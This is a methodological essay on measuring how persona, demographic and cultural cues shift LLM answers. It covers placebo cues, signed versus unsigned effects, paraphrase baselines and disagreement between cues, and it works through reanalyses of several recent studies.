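Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated a signed test with one run per case under each condition. A demographic cue raised the probability of a decision by ten percentage points in every case. The flip rate was about 12 per cent, less than one percentage point above the floor. The signed test detected the effect in 15 per cent of simulations with 50 cases and 94 per cent with 300 cases.

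The signed test almost never found an effect that was positive in half the cases and negative in the other half, because the changes cancelled out. A cultural study is likely to have such effects, since a Japanese persona should raise agreement with some statements and lower it with others. Measuring whether each change moves towards or away from Japanese people's own answers prevents this cancellation.

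Comparisons with paraphrases can hide effects in a similar way. Yang and colleagues reanalysed 70 scenarios in which a model makes a yes-or-no decision about a person. On Llama 3.1 70B, describing the person as Black rather than White raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 73 per cent. But neither this effect nor any of the 13 others they tested was significantly larger than the effect of a matched paraphrase.

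Their tests compared the size of the changes but ignored the direction. Suppose each paraphrase shifts the log-odds by 2 (a made-up figure), upwards in half the scenarios and downwards in the rest. If a cue causes similar random shifts and also adds 1 every time, its typical shift is $\sqrt{2^2+1^2} \approx 2.2$, hardly more than the paraphrase's. But averaged over 70 scenarios, the random shifts would mostly cancel, leaving a standard error of about 0.24, and the added 1 would be obvious. A cue can therefore have a consistent effect without causing much larger changes than a paraphrase.

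### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

If a paraphrase changes the meaning of a question, a different answer may be reasonable. Counting that answer as noise makes the paraphrase baseline too high and real effects of the cue harder to detect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and point out that even a small change of wording in a medical text can alter its emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable.

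One of their own paraphrases, for example, added a comparison that the patient had never made. The patient had described an intense ache in the arms after sneezing. To match a very heavy edit, GPT-5.2 expanded the description and added that the pain was "more of an ache than a sharp stab", which a doctor might treat as new information. The light paraphrases in the gender tests had much less room for such additions.

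Human checks suggest that most paraphrases keep the original meaning, at least for simple instructions. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators compared 328 rewritten instructions with the originals. They disagreed on 39, and after these were reviewed, 319 of the 328 (97.3 per cent) counted as equivalent.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), annotators rated how closely pairs of reworded prompts described the same task, giving an average score of 76 out of 100. An automatic similarity measure gave the same set of prompts 0.93 out of 1, so a high automatic score doesn't guarantee that people will see two prompts as equivalent.

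Small losses of meaning in a paraphrase are easy to overlook. In an example from *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), a question asks which two terms describe the weather, and the paraphrase changes the answer option "wind direction and amount of erosion" to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The content is the same, but the new version no longer consists of two terms. In a cultural prompt, replacing "a Japanese person" with "a person living in Japan" can also change the meaning, because only the second clearly includes a Brazilian who has moved to Osaka.

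Researchers can screen paraphrases before showing them to the model under test. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a strict screen in which two other models separately judged 285 rewritten questions. Each rewrite had to keep the meaning and constraints of the task, read naturally, and differ substantially in wording. The researchers excluded any rewrite that either judge objected to, which left 262. They also read 50 paraphrases themselves and found no changes of meaning. For a cultural survey, at least some of the readers should come from the cultures in the study, since they are more likely to notice when a synonym has different connotations.

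### When a cue fails to beat the baseline

A cue that changes no more answers than a paraphrase may still have an effect. On the smaller model in the MedQA test, the gender swap flipped 0.8 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase. The reported p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the true excess could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to +3 points. On yes-or-no questions, a cue that shifts the probability of "yes" by 17 points on every item could produce an excess of only three points over the rerun floor.

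Young and Matthews distinguished between failing to detect a difference and showing that it was small, which requires a different test. They showed that every average difference in pain ratings was less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. For opioid decisions in their first study, which had only six cases, they couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so they reported only that they had detected no difference.

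## Size and direction: when a placebo moves answers as much as a persona

A placebo cue can change as many answers as a cultural cue but have a different effect, because the changes may go in different directions. Suppose a model rates the politeness of 100 emails from 1 to 5, and a persona changes 20 of the ratings by one point each. If all 20 go up, the average rating rises by 0.20. If ten go up and ten go down, the average stays the same. In both cases, the ratings change by an average of 0.20 points per email if direction is ignored.

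If $x_i$ is the rating of email $i$ without the cue and $y_i$ is the rating with it, the two measures are

$$\text{size}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |y_i-x_i|, \qquad \text{signed effect}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i-x_i).$$

As with flip rates, a cue can have a signed effect without making the changes any larger. Neither measure shows whether the answers became more accurate.

### Ages and star signs

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* compared the size of demographic and placebo effects. Two models released in 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness and 3,717 emails for politeness on five-point scales. The demographic prompts gave the model a gender, race, age, occupation and level of education, copied from people who had rated the same texts. The placebo prompts gave it a height, a star sign, a house number, something it enjoyed (food,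 sleep or friends) and a favourite colour, all chosen at random.

The study compared both sets of ratings with those from two prompts that contained no personal details, and averaged the absolute differences. It reports the averages for demographic personas, but the placebo averages below are calculated from its appendix, which lists a figure for each placebo detail, such as a particular height or star sign.

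| Model and task | Demographic personas | Placebo personas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, offensiveness | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Claude, offensiveness | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, politeness | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Claude, politeness | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The placebo personas moved the ratings further in three of the four comparisons. Judged only by the size of the shift, a star sign and a house number matter about as much as race and gender.

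The wording of the prompts may have inflated the placebo figures. One of the two comparison prompts used the same sentence frame as the demographic prompt, describing "a person of any gender, any race, any age" and so on. Changing "any gender" to "gender female" is a smaller edit than replacing the whole list with heights and colours, and larger edits tend to change more answers. A fairer comparison prompt for the placebo would have said "any height, any star sign".

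The researchers acknowledge that the placebo shifts are substantial but argue that the demographic ones are more systematic. In their clearest example, Claude's politeness ratings shifted by 0.16 for personas aged 18 to 24, and the shift grew almost steadily with age to 0.26 for those over 65. They also note that GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings shifted by 0.29 for non-binary personas, compared with 0.18 for men and 0.20 for women. They found no comparable pattern among the placebos, and suggest that the placebo shifts may be trendless fluctuations that look large only because the measure ignores direction.

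That last argument applies equally to the demographic shifts, which come from the same measure. A shift of 0.26 for older personas could mean that Claude rated about a quarter of the emails one point more polite, one point less polite, or some mixture. The study takes the pattern to mean that Claude becomes more sensitive to politeness when it plays an older person, but unsigned differences can't show what that sensitivity consists of.

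As the researchers note, they also ran each experiment only once and did no follow-up significance tests. Both models used their default settings, so part of every figure in the table is presumably variation that would appear if the same prompt ran twice. Without repeat runs, there is no estimate of that variation to subtract.

A rough check suggests that the age pattern is nonetheless real. If most shifts are either zero or one point, an average shift of 0.2 over about 1,100 ratings has a standard error of roughly 0.012. Ten age groups with no true differences would then typically span a range of about 0.04, but the actual range was 0.10. Favourite colours are a good comparison because there were eleven, with about 1,000 ratings each, and their range on the same task and model was 0.05.

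The other patterns are weaker. Claude's offensiveness ratings shifted by 0.17 for Pisces and 0.27 for Cancer, a gap as wide as the one between the youngest and oldest personas on politeness. Each star sign had fewer than 400 ratings, so chance alone would produce a range of about 0.07. The 0.29 shift for non-binary personas comes from only 124 ratings, and GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings shifted by the same amount for Cancer personas.

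One placebo, height, produced an orderly trend in Claude's offensiveness ratings. Personas between 140 and 180 cm tall had shifts of 0.19 or 0.20, while those of 190 cm or more had shifts of 0.22 to 0.24. This may be chance, since there were many places for such a trend to appear. Height may also not be perfectly neutral, because it is associated with sex and, at 140 cm, with childhood. Either way, the contrast between structured demographics and patternless placebos is less sharp than the study suggests. The age trend appeared only in Claude's politeness ratings, not in its offensiveness ratings or in GPT-4o's ratings on either task.

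The design also favours the demographic personas. The placebo details were assigned at random, so personas with a given star sign had a typical mix of heights and colours. The demographic details came from real people, among whom age correlates with retirement and perhaps with education. Claude's politeness shift was 0.25 for retired personas and 0.16 for students, and it was also larger for personas with graduate degrees than for those who had stopped at high school. Some of the apparent effect of age may therefore come from another attribute. Assigning the demographic details at random would have separated these effects.

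### Opposite effects that cancel

Although keeping the sign solves one problem, it can create another. *FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) tested how well simulated traders stick to an assigned investment style. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded for 200 simulated days in a market with no clear trend. It played an aggressive trader who should hold 20 per cent of the portfolio in cash, a balanced one (50 per cent) and a cautious one (100 per cent).

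Each trader received its instructions at the start. In one condition, it also got a daily reminder of its investment style. In the placebo condition, it instead got a notice of similar length in the same position, stating that the simulation was for research and that past performance guaranteed nothing. The table shows the average gap between each trader's cash and its target, as a fraction of the portfolio.

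| Trader | No added text | Placebo notice | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.300 |
| Cautious | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.730 |
| Balanced | 0.409 | 0.454 | 0.394 |
| Average | 0.500 | 0.532 | 0.475 |

The reminder moved the aggressive trader 0.112 further from its target and the cautious one 0.173 closer. These effects nearly cancel, so the average change was only −0.025. The placebo notice affected those two traders much less, but it shifted all three traders in the same direction, for an average change of +0.032. When Safder and colleagues pooled the traders, the placebo had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.041) and the reminder did not (p = 0.890). A researcher who looked only at the pooled result would conclude that only the placebo mattered.

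Safder and colleagues rightly say that each persona needs a separate comparison. They also describe the reminder's effects as an order of magnitude larger than the placebo's, but this is true only for the aggressive trader. The reminder's effect was less than four times the placebo's for the cautious trader and smaller than the placebo's for the balanced one. These ratios are very uncertain because they come from one model, one market and five runs per trader in each condition.

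Distance from a target also may not show whether a trader held too much cash or too little. The aggressive trader's target was 20 per cent, so it could fall short by at most 0.2. Its average distance of 0.300 therefore means that it held more than 40 per cent in cash on at least some days. Its reminder included instructions to chase big wins and to sell if a trend broke, and in a market without trends the second instruction may have had more effect. The cautious trader's average cash holding rose in the right direction, from about 10 to 27 per cent, but stayed far below the required 100.

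The effects of a cultural persona can cancel across items in the same way. A researcher can avoid this by using survey data to predict the direction of change for each item beforehand, then counting how often answers move in the predicted direction.

### A consistent effect can still be irrelevant

A cue's effect is less likely to be random if it is consistent, but it may still be irrelevant to the question. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, varied whether a simulated user liked or disliked risk, then asked about something unrelated, such as whether the user would choose a bright orange phone case or a muted grey one. The risk preference changed the choice of style or colour in all thirteen models they tested.

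Changing a user's stated trait can shift a model's answer on an unrelated matter even when the prompt says the user has no preference on that matter. Ren and colleagues tested this with five open models in 477 synthetic scenarios. Changing the target trait (attitude to risk in some scenarios, to time in others) moved the probability of the unrelated choice by more than 15 percentage points in 38 to 76 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. When they stated a definite preference instead, such as for muted colours, shifts this large occurred in at most 3.6 per cent of scenarios.

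The remaining shifts were systematic. In 1,240 cases the choice moved by more than 15 points both with and without the statement of neutrality, and in 1,237 of those it moved in the same direction both times. Ren and colleagues also found that the models could correctly report having no colour preference while colour affected their decisions. In a simulated investment task, adding colour labels to the brochures changed the estimated effect of risk preference by 25.5 percentage points.

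These shifts depend on the cue's meaning, presumably because text about daring people also tends to mention bright colours. A house number has no such associations, so a placebo comparison would make the shift look like a real effect of risk preference, which in a sense it is. Similarly, "from Japan" might reliably make a model prefer muted colours, but only a comparison with Japanese people's own choices could show whether they prefer them too.

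### Right direction, wrong answer

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) made that comparison for demographic profiles in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They tested 23 open models on three rating tasks. Two of the tasks used the same collection of comments and emails as the star-sign study, and the third asked how intimate a tweet was. They read the probability each model gave to each of the five ratings instead of sampling an answer, which avoided sampling noise.

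They then scored how closely these probabilities matched the ratings from people in the relevant group. If $P_k$ is the model's probability of a rating of $k$ or lower, and $Q_k$ is the share of the group who gave such a rating, the similarity is

$$s = 1-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}|P_k-Q_k|.$$

Similarity runs from 0, when the model and the group are at opposite ends of the scale, to 1, when they match perfectly. The effect of a profile is the similarity with the profile minus the similarity without it.

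One of their examples shows that a larger shift in answers can bring a smaller gain in accuracy. Four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a comment about politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. The men gave two 2s and two 3s, while the women gave two 1s, a 3 and a 5, so both groups averaged 2.5. The published probabilities for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model give an average rating of 3.47 without a profile, 2.45 when the model answered as a man and 1.20 when it answered as a woman. The female profile moved the average more than twice as far as the male profile, but it overshot the women's average and raised the similarity to their ratings only from 0.64 to 0.67. The male profile raised the similarity to the men's ratings from 0.76 to 0.91.

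Over the full data, the effect depended on how the model was trained. For base models, trained only to continue text, profiles improved the match for every racial, gender and educational group. For instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests, profiles improved the match for White annotators and for men but worsened it for Black and Asian annotators and for women. The harm was greatest on offensiveness. Asking a model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black annotators by 0.074, and asking it to answer as a Black woman lowered its similarity to Black women by 0.087. With a second template, written as an interview, profiles still worsened the match for minority groups and did worse on average.

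Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile moves the model towards a stereotype of the group. They had no placebo condition, so they can't tell how much of the movement any profile would have caused. Their published averages allow a rough substitute. The table shows each racial group's average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, next to the shift that the group's profile caused in the instruction-tuned models. Both are relative to their means across the three groups. Subtracting the mean shift removes any effect that all three profiles share.

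| Group | Offensiveness, annotators | Offensiveness, models | Politeness, annotators | Politeness, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.028 | −0.047 | −0.001 | +0.023 |
| Black | +0.042 | +0.059 | +0.028 | −0.025 |
| Asian | −0.013 | −0.011 | −0.027 | +0.001 |

The models matched the human pattern on offensiveness. Black annotators rated the comments more offensive than the other two groups did, and the Black profile raised the models' ratings most, though it exaggerated the difference by about 40 per cent. By the standards of this field, that is good evidence of demographic conditioning. The models nearly reversed the human pattern on politeness, where Black annotators gave the highest ratings but the Black profile raised the models' ratings least.

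Profiles did the most harm on the offensiveness task. Occhipinti and colleagues found that the more a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the further the model moved from the group. This is probably because the instruction-tuned models already rated the comments too high, so raising the ratings increased the error even for groups that found the comments more offensive than average. On the politeness task, the models rated emails too low without a profile, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people, so almost any increase improved the match. Only five of the eleven profiles moved ratings in the direction in which the group differed from the average.

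A model's accuracy can fall when it responds correctly to a group's identity and rise when it responds incorrectly, so a cultural study needs both a placebo comparison and survey data.

### When personas do improve accuracy

Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*. Six open models predicted the answers to 20 questions in each of four large surveys from the United States and Germany, with and without a persona written from five of each respondent's other answers. On average, the predicted distribution of answers was closer to the real one with personas, regardless of how the researchers chose the five attributes. Attributes that correlated strongly with the question in the survey data worked better than those a language model had picked as important.

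The ranking is good evidence that relevant content helps, but the overall advantage of personas is harder to interpret. Without a persona, the model received the same prompt thousands of times and probably gave much the same answer each time. Adding personas produced thousands of different prompts, and any variety in the prompts will tend to spread the answers out. That alone would improve the match on questions that divide the public, which is where personas worked best. One method used the same five attributes for every question, chosen only because people's answers to them varied a lot, and it still beat using no persona.

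A placebo condition would show how much of the gain comes from variety. Each simulated respondent could get a random star sign, house number and favourite colour. If variety adds nothing, the predicted distribution should be no better than it was without personas. Fröhling and colleagues could also shuffle the real personas among the respondents and check the predictions for each person. Shuffling would leave the overall distribution unchanged, so a good match at that level doesn't show that the model connected the right attributes with the right answers.

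### Country prompts without a placebo

Luther and Brown's study, in which French-prompted models landed closer to the United States, has the opposite gap in its evidence. It measured accuracy by comparing eight models with real survey values for six countries, but it had no placebo. They report that, summed over the six countries, naming the right country moved GPT-5's answers 16.7 per cent closer to the survey values and Llama 3.1's answers 27.3 per cent further away.

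Those percentages use the distance after prompting as the denominator. Measured against the starting distance, as is more usual, GPT-5 came 14.3 per cent closer and Llama moved 37.6 per cent further away. Llama had started closer to the six countries than any other model, with a total distance of 699 points, against 1,174 for GPT-5. As with GPT-4o's answers for Finland, the two results may reflect the models' starting distances as much as the information they hold about the countries.

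Luther and Brown published the distance from every prompt to every country, which allows a partial check. If the meaning of "Japan" matters, a model prompted as Japanese should be closer to Japan than the same model prompted as Chinese, French or anything else. The table compares the distance under the right country's prompt with the average distance under the five wrong ones, both summed over the target countries.

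| Model and targets | No country named | Right country | Wrong country, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all six countries | 1,174 | 1,006 | 1,233 |
| GPT-5, without the United States | 1,087 | 923 | 1,002 |
| Llama 3.1, all six countries | 699 | 962 | 1,121 |
| Llama 3.1, without the United States | 518 | 831 | 880 |

For both models, naming the right country worked better on average than naming a wrong one. This is some sign of cultural conditioning, even in Llama, which seems to have failed completely if judged by the headline figure alone. But much of the advantage comes from the United States. For the other five countries, naming the right one brought GPT-5's answers 164 points closer and naming a wrong one brought them 84 points closer, so about half of the improvement didn't require the right country.

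The individual results are less impressive than the averages. Of the six prompts given to GPT-5, the matching one brought it closest to the country only for France. The model was 181 points from China with the China prompt and 84 with the Iran prompt. With so few countries and one phrase for each, a few chance results like these could change the averages a lot.

Even a prompt that names the wrong country may make any model answer less like an American. Luther and Brown could have isolated that effect with a prompt that names no country, such as "You are an average person from Flat 12 answering a survey question". If this had also brought GPT-5 about 170 points closer to the six countries, its apparent improvement would need no cultural explanation. If Llama's distance had stayed near 700 with the flat number, the country names must have caused the increase seen with the country prompts, perhaps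 by calling up exaggerated national stereotypes. If the flat number had also pushed Llama's distance to 900 or more, its unprompted answers probably just happened to sit near the middle of the six countries, and almost any added detail would have moved them away.

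## Whether different cues for the same culture agree

A house number can change as many answers as a country does, but unlike a house number, a country can be replaced by other cues with a similar meaning. If a model responds to Japanese culture, then "You are from Japan", the name Yumi, a fondness for miso soup and a prompt written in Japanese should all move its answers in the same direction on the same items. These four cues share hardly any tokens, so there is no reason to expect the arbitrary effects of particular tokens to agree in this way. Cues for different cultures should also have different effects. If Yumi and Gustavo change every answer in the same way, the model may be responding only to the presence of a name.

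Disagreement is harder to interpret, partly because cues differ in strength. "You are from Japan" states a nationality, while liking miso soup is only weak evidence of one, since many people outside Japan like it too. Cues also carry other information, as when a name suggests someone's age or class. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), a demographic study, used three published lists of American first names. One list of names for Black women includes Bessie, Hattie and Minnie, and another includes Alaiyah, Jakyra and Taniyah, which sound like names from different generations. A list for White men includes Boruch and Kacper, names more typical of Orthodox Jewish and Polish families than of White Americans in general. So even two names for the same group may produce different responses for reasons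 unrelated to the group.

### Four ways to signal race or gender

Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, asking for advice on healthcare, salaries and the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. The researchers signalled race in four ways: a first name, a statement such as "User is a Black male", an earlier conversation written by a member of the group, or a translation of the question into African American English. They signalled gender in the first three ways.

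For each of the nine combinations of model and task, they divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each cue. They used the conclusion supported by most cues as the reference. A single cue contradicted it in 32.4 per cent of cases for race (23 of 71) and 22.6 per cent for gender (14 of 62). In eight of the nine combinations, for both race and gender, at least two cues pointed in clearly opposite directions.

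Tonneau and colleagues conclude that an audit with one cue would get the direction wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. That is slightly too strong, because they sorted each result as better outcomes for one group, better outcomes for the other, or no difference. A cue that showed no difference where most cues showed one counts as a contradiction, although it doesn't show the opposite direction. Three of the seven or eight cues in each combination were also name lists, which helps explain why names rarely contradicted the majority while dialect did so in six of nine. The differences were small, with ratios from 0.92 to 1.08, so the conclusions often changed because the racial gap was close to zero.

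### Signal strength and linguistic baggage

To find out why the cues disagreed, Tonneau and colleagues measured each cue's signal strength and linguistic differences. They measured signal strength by asking the models to infer the user's race from the same prompts. For linguistic differences, they mainly used the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates reading difficulty from word and sentence length. The table shows the results for cues meant to signal a Black user, with the grade and length averaged over all prompts of that type. Prompts without a cue averaged 42 words.

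| Cue | Llama 3.1 infers "Black" (%) | GPT-5.2 infers "Black" (%) | OLMo 2 infers "Black" (%) | Change in reading grade | Words in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4 | 99.3 | 65.1 | +1.6 | 49 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 9.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 | 42 |
| Names (three lists) | 4.7 to 11.2 | 8.6 to 35.6 | 0.0 | +1.1 to +1.3 | 48 |
| Earlier conversation (two sources) | 0.1 to 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | +4.5 to +5.1 | 182 to 288 |

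An explicit statement of race is a strong signal and adds only a few words. An earlier conversation hardly signals race but makes the prompt at least four times as long. If these two cues have different effects, race is a poor explanation for the difference.

Tonneau and colleagues then estimated how each property related to the answer, comparing different versions of the same question:

$$\text{answer} = \text{question} + \beta_1(\text{inferred race}) + \beta_2(\text{cued race}) + \beta_3(\text{reading grade}) + \text{error}.$$

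In GPT-5.2's salary advice, an inference that the user was Black was associated with a recommendation $1,239 higher. A cue meant to signal a Black user raised the recommendation by only $238, and each additional reading grade lowered it by $254. Reading grade was a significant predictor in all nine combinations, and inferred race was significant in seven. In Llama's healthcare advice, a prompt five reading grades harder was about six percentage points less likely to get a recommendation to see a doctor, compared with a five-point change associated with inferred race.

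Nobody assigned the inferred race at random, so this is a statistical adjustment rather than an experiment. The models inferred "Black" far more often from explicit statements than from any other cue, and the equation has no term for the type of cue, so part of the $1,239 could come from some other feature of explicit statements. Reading grade is also a crude summary of style. When Tonneau and colleagues added controls for length, vocabulary, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness, the effect of inferred race on Llama's legal advice fell from 4.1 percentage points to 0.4, though most of the other significant effects remained.

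OLMo 2 gives the clearest evidence that a cue can change a model's answers without signalling the group. It never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet it recommended salaries 8 per cent lower when the question was in African American English. This harms speakers of the dialect just as much whether or not the model infers their race. But researchers can't tell from this result how the model treats Black users in general. A cultural study would have the same problem if non-native English changed a model's advice without suggesting any country.

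### High correlations can be misleading

Two cues can produce similar averages while changing the answers to different questions, so Tonneau and colleagues also compared the changes on each question. They subtracted the uncued answer from the cued answer, then correlated these differences between cues. The correlation was about 0.99 between different lists of names, 0.84 between names and explicit statements, and 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. These figures suggest strong agreement within one type of cue and partial agreement between types.

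However, the changes for Black and White users with the same type of cue had a correlation of 0.98. So names may agree with one another simply because they are names. The method also produces high correlations by itself, because every change is measured from the same uncued answers. Suppose that names have no effect at all. Each open model answered an uncued question three times, but it answered the version with a Black name 300 times per list (100 names, three runs each). The average over 300 runs has little random error, so nearly all of the apparent change comes from error in the uncued average, which is identical for both lists. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single answer, the expected correlation between the two lists is

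$$\frac{\sigma^2/3}{\sigma^2/3+\sigma^2/300} \approx 0.99.$$

This matches the reported figure, although it assumes that names have no effect. The cues did have some real effects. GPT-5.2 recommended medical care in 72 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the type of cue, and that spread was far larger than the variation between reruns. But the correlations can't show how well those effects agree.

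Using separate uncued runs for each cue would remove the shared error. A better solution for cultural work is to leave out the uncued answers and compare two cultures within each type of cue. For item $i$ and cue type $k$, the researcher would calculate

$$d_{ik} = x_{ik}(\text{Japan}) - x_{ik}(\text{Brazil}),$$

where $x_{ik}$ is the average answer, and then correlate these differences between countries, names and dishes. Any effect of simply having a name or a dish in the prompt drops out if it is the same for both cultures. Random error can still make the correlation low when the cues agree, so a weak correlation, like those between countries, names and foods in the 2024 placebo experiment, isn't enough to show that they disagree.

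In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models six kinds of demographic cue and reported correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues. They correlated the answers, not the changes in the answers, so this seemingly much better agreement doesn't show that the cues have similar effects. A question that gets "yes" under one cue will usually get "yes" under another, whatever the cues do. If different cues shift the answers in unrelated ways, and the variance of those shifts is 5 per cent of the variance between questions, the correlation will still be 1/1.05, or about 0.95.

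Comparisons between groups depended much more on the cue. Weeber and colleagues looked for differences by age, gender and race on eight tasks, with 24 comparisons for each cue. They found significant differences in only one comparison when a name appeared in the system prompt (the model's background instructions), but in 20 when the user stated the attribute. This may only mean that a name is a weaker signal, but signal strength less easily explains why one difference changed direction between cues. When the models judged whether people in online posts were at fault, Black personas tended to get more accurate answers than White ones if the cue was an earlier conversation, and less accurate ones if the prompt stated their race.

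There is less evidence on cultural cues. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations with slots for details such as a shopping website. They filled the slots with neutral phrases ("an online platform") or with details from one of ten countries, such as the French retailer Fnac. A third version kept the neutral phrases and added a statement such as "I am from France". The models then described a time of day or a quantity, for example by choosing between "afternoon" and "evening".

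Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed its answers least often for Brazil when the user stated the country (6.1 per cent) and most often for Brazil when the conversation only hinted at it (10.6 per cent). Miao and colleagues suggest that the hints were ambiguous because Brazil shares them with other Latin American countries. But each figure comes from 132 conversations, so the difference is between 8 changed answers and 14. If the true rate were the same for all ten countries and their answers varied independently, the highest and lowest rates would typically be about seven percentage points apart. They were just over five points apart with each kind of cue, so chance could explain Brazil's move from last to first.

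### Prompt language and country label

Many people signal their culture to a model by writing in their own language. The April 2026 audit *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* tested whether this has the same effect as naming a country. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The prompts were in English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Comparing these four conditions in pairs gives two estimates of the effect of naming the country and two of the effect of the language.

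| Comparison | What it should isolate |
|---|---|
| English with label, minus English without | The label, for a prompt in English |
| Local language with label, minus local language without | The label, when the language already suggests a country |
| Local language without label, minus English without | The language, when nothing else suggests a country |
| Local language with label, minus English with label | The language, when the user has named the country |

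If a prompt's language and its country label suggest the same culture, each should have less effect when the other is present. For example, a user who writes in Hindi and adds "I am from India" gives the model little new information.

Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). In English, adding a label made the advice more collectivist by 0.55 standard deviations for Claude, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 1.21 for Gemini, though Claude's interval included zero. Using the local language without a label also made all three models' advice more collectivist, but by smaller amounts, and only Gemini's interval excluded zero.

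This apparent agreement has the same weakness as the demographic correlations, because both effects are measured against the same baseline of ten English replies per model. The scoring models were also given the name of the user's country. They presumably scored the English baseline as advice to an American and the labelled replies as advice to an Indian or a Brazilian, so the scores could differ even if the advice did not. The Nigerian prompts without a label could be used to check this. Nigeria's "local language" was English, so these prompts were identical to the baseline, and any consistent difference in their scores would come from the scoring models.

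Comparing the two labelled conditions avoids this problem, since the judges saw the same country both times. With the label in place, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.144 points more collectivist (p = 0.017) and Gemini's 0.139 points more individualist (p = 0.034). For Gemini, the language and the label therefore had opposite effects. GPT-5.4's advice also became more individualist, by 0.094 points (p = 0.097), and the audit concludes that the model responds to the label regardless of language. That conclusion is too strong, because GPT-5.4's shift was two thirds the size of Gemini's. If we correct for three tests, Gemini's result is no longer significant and Claude's is borderline.

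The comparison also changes more than the user's language. Google Translate produced the prompts, and a translation can be more formal than the original. If the models replied in the language of the prompt, the judges were also comparing Hindi text with English text. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted cultural references from stories and news articles that 12 models had written in English, French and Chinese. They trained a classifier to identify the original language, and it was right 99.1 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 72.1 per cent after they translated the references into English, and to 55.8 per cent after they also masked the names. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent. A judge might likewise treat a Chinese name as evidence of a Chinese outlook. Translating all the replies into one language and masking names before scoring would reduce this risk.

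The four conditions also lack mismatched pairs, such as a Hindi prompt from someone who says they are from Brazil. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) included mismatches by crossing English and simplified Chinese prompts with an American cue, a Chinese cue or neither. Mismatched pairs show which cue the answers follow when the two disagree, and they also serve as a kind of placebo for translation. If Hindi has the same effect whether the user claims to be Indian or Brazilian, the effect may come from the translation or the model's habits in Hindi.

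### Attributes that nobody mentioned

Changing one attribute in a prompt can change others that the prompt leaves out, as when a higher price led GPT-4o mini to simulate a shopper who had also paid more last time. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this user drift. In one example, two health-coaching programs each talk to a simulated user described as a 30-year-old man. The model may portray a serious athlete in response to the more technical coach and a less active man in response to the other. If the less active man is more satisfied, the reason may be that he is easier to please, not that his coach is better.

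To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about something the experiment shouldn't affect, which they call a negative control outcome. They measure how far the answers differ between conditions. For a country cue, the measure would be

$$\text{TVD}=\tfrac12\sum_z\left|P(z\mid\text{Japan})-P(z\mid\text{Brazil})\right|,$$

where $z$ runs over the possible answers, such as age groups. As Lin and colleagues note, this measure is above zero even when nothing has changed. With 20 runs per country and two equally likely answers, chance alone produces an average difference of about 13 percentage points, so it needs a rerun floor too.

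Their remedy is to write the missing attributes into the prompt. They ask the simulated users in both conditions for an attribute, pick one of the answers at random, and use it in both conditions. This reduced the bias when the attribute was clearly relevant to the experiment. Adding less relevant attributes gave inconsistent results and sometimes made the bias worse.

Choosing which attributes to hold constant is harder when prompts vary culture, because populations differ in attributes such as age. People in Japan are older on average than people in Brazil, so a model that simulates an older respondent for Japan may be representing the population correctly. A researcher who wants to simulate a national survey should let age vary realistically, while one who wants to know how the model portrays a 30-year-old in each country should state the age in both prompts.

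How the prompt states an attribute also matters. Ren and colleagues found that risk preference hardly affects a choice of colour when the prompt gives a definite colour preference, but often still affects it when the prompt says the user has none. The definite version is an easier test because a model can pass by choosing the stated colour, while the neutral version tests whether it can ignore an irrelevant trait without a stated preference to follow. On 160 newly written questions, half varying attitude to risk and half attitude to time, 51 to 81 per cent of the unrelated choices still shifted under the neutral version, depending on the model. Longer biographies didn't reliably help.

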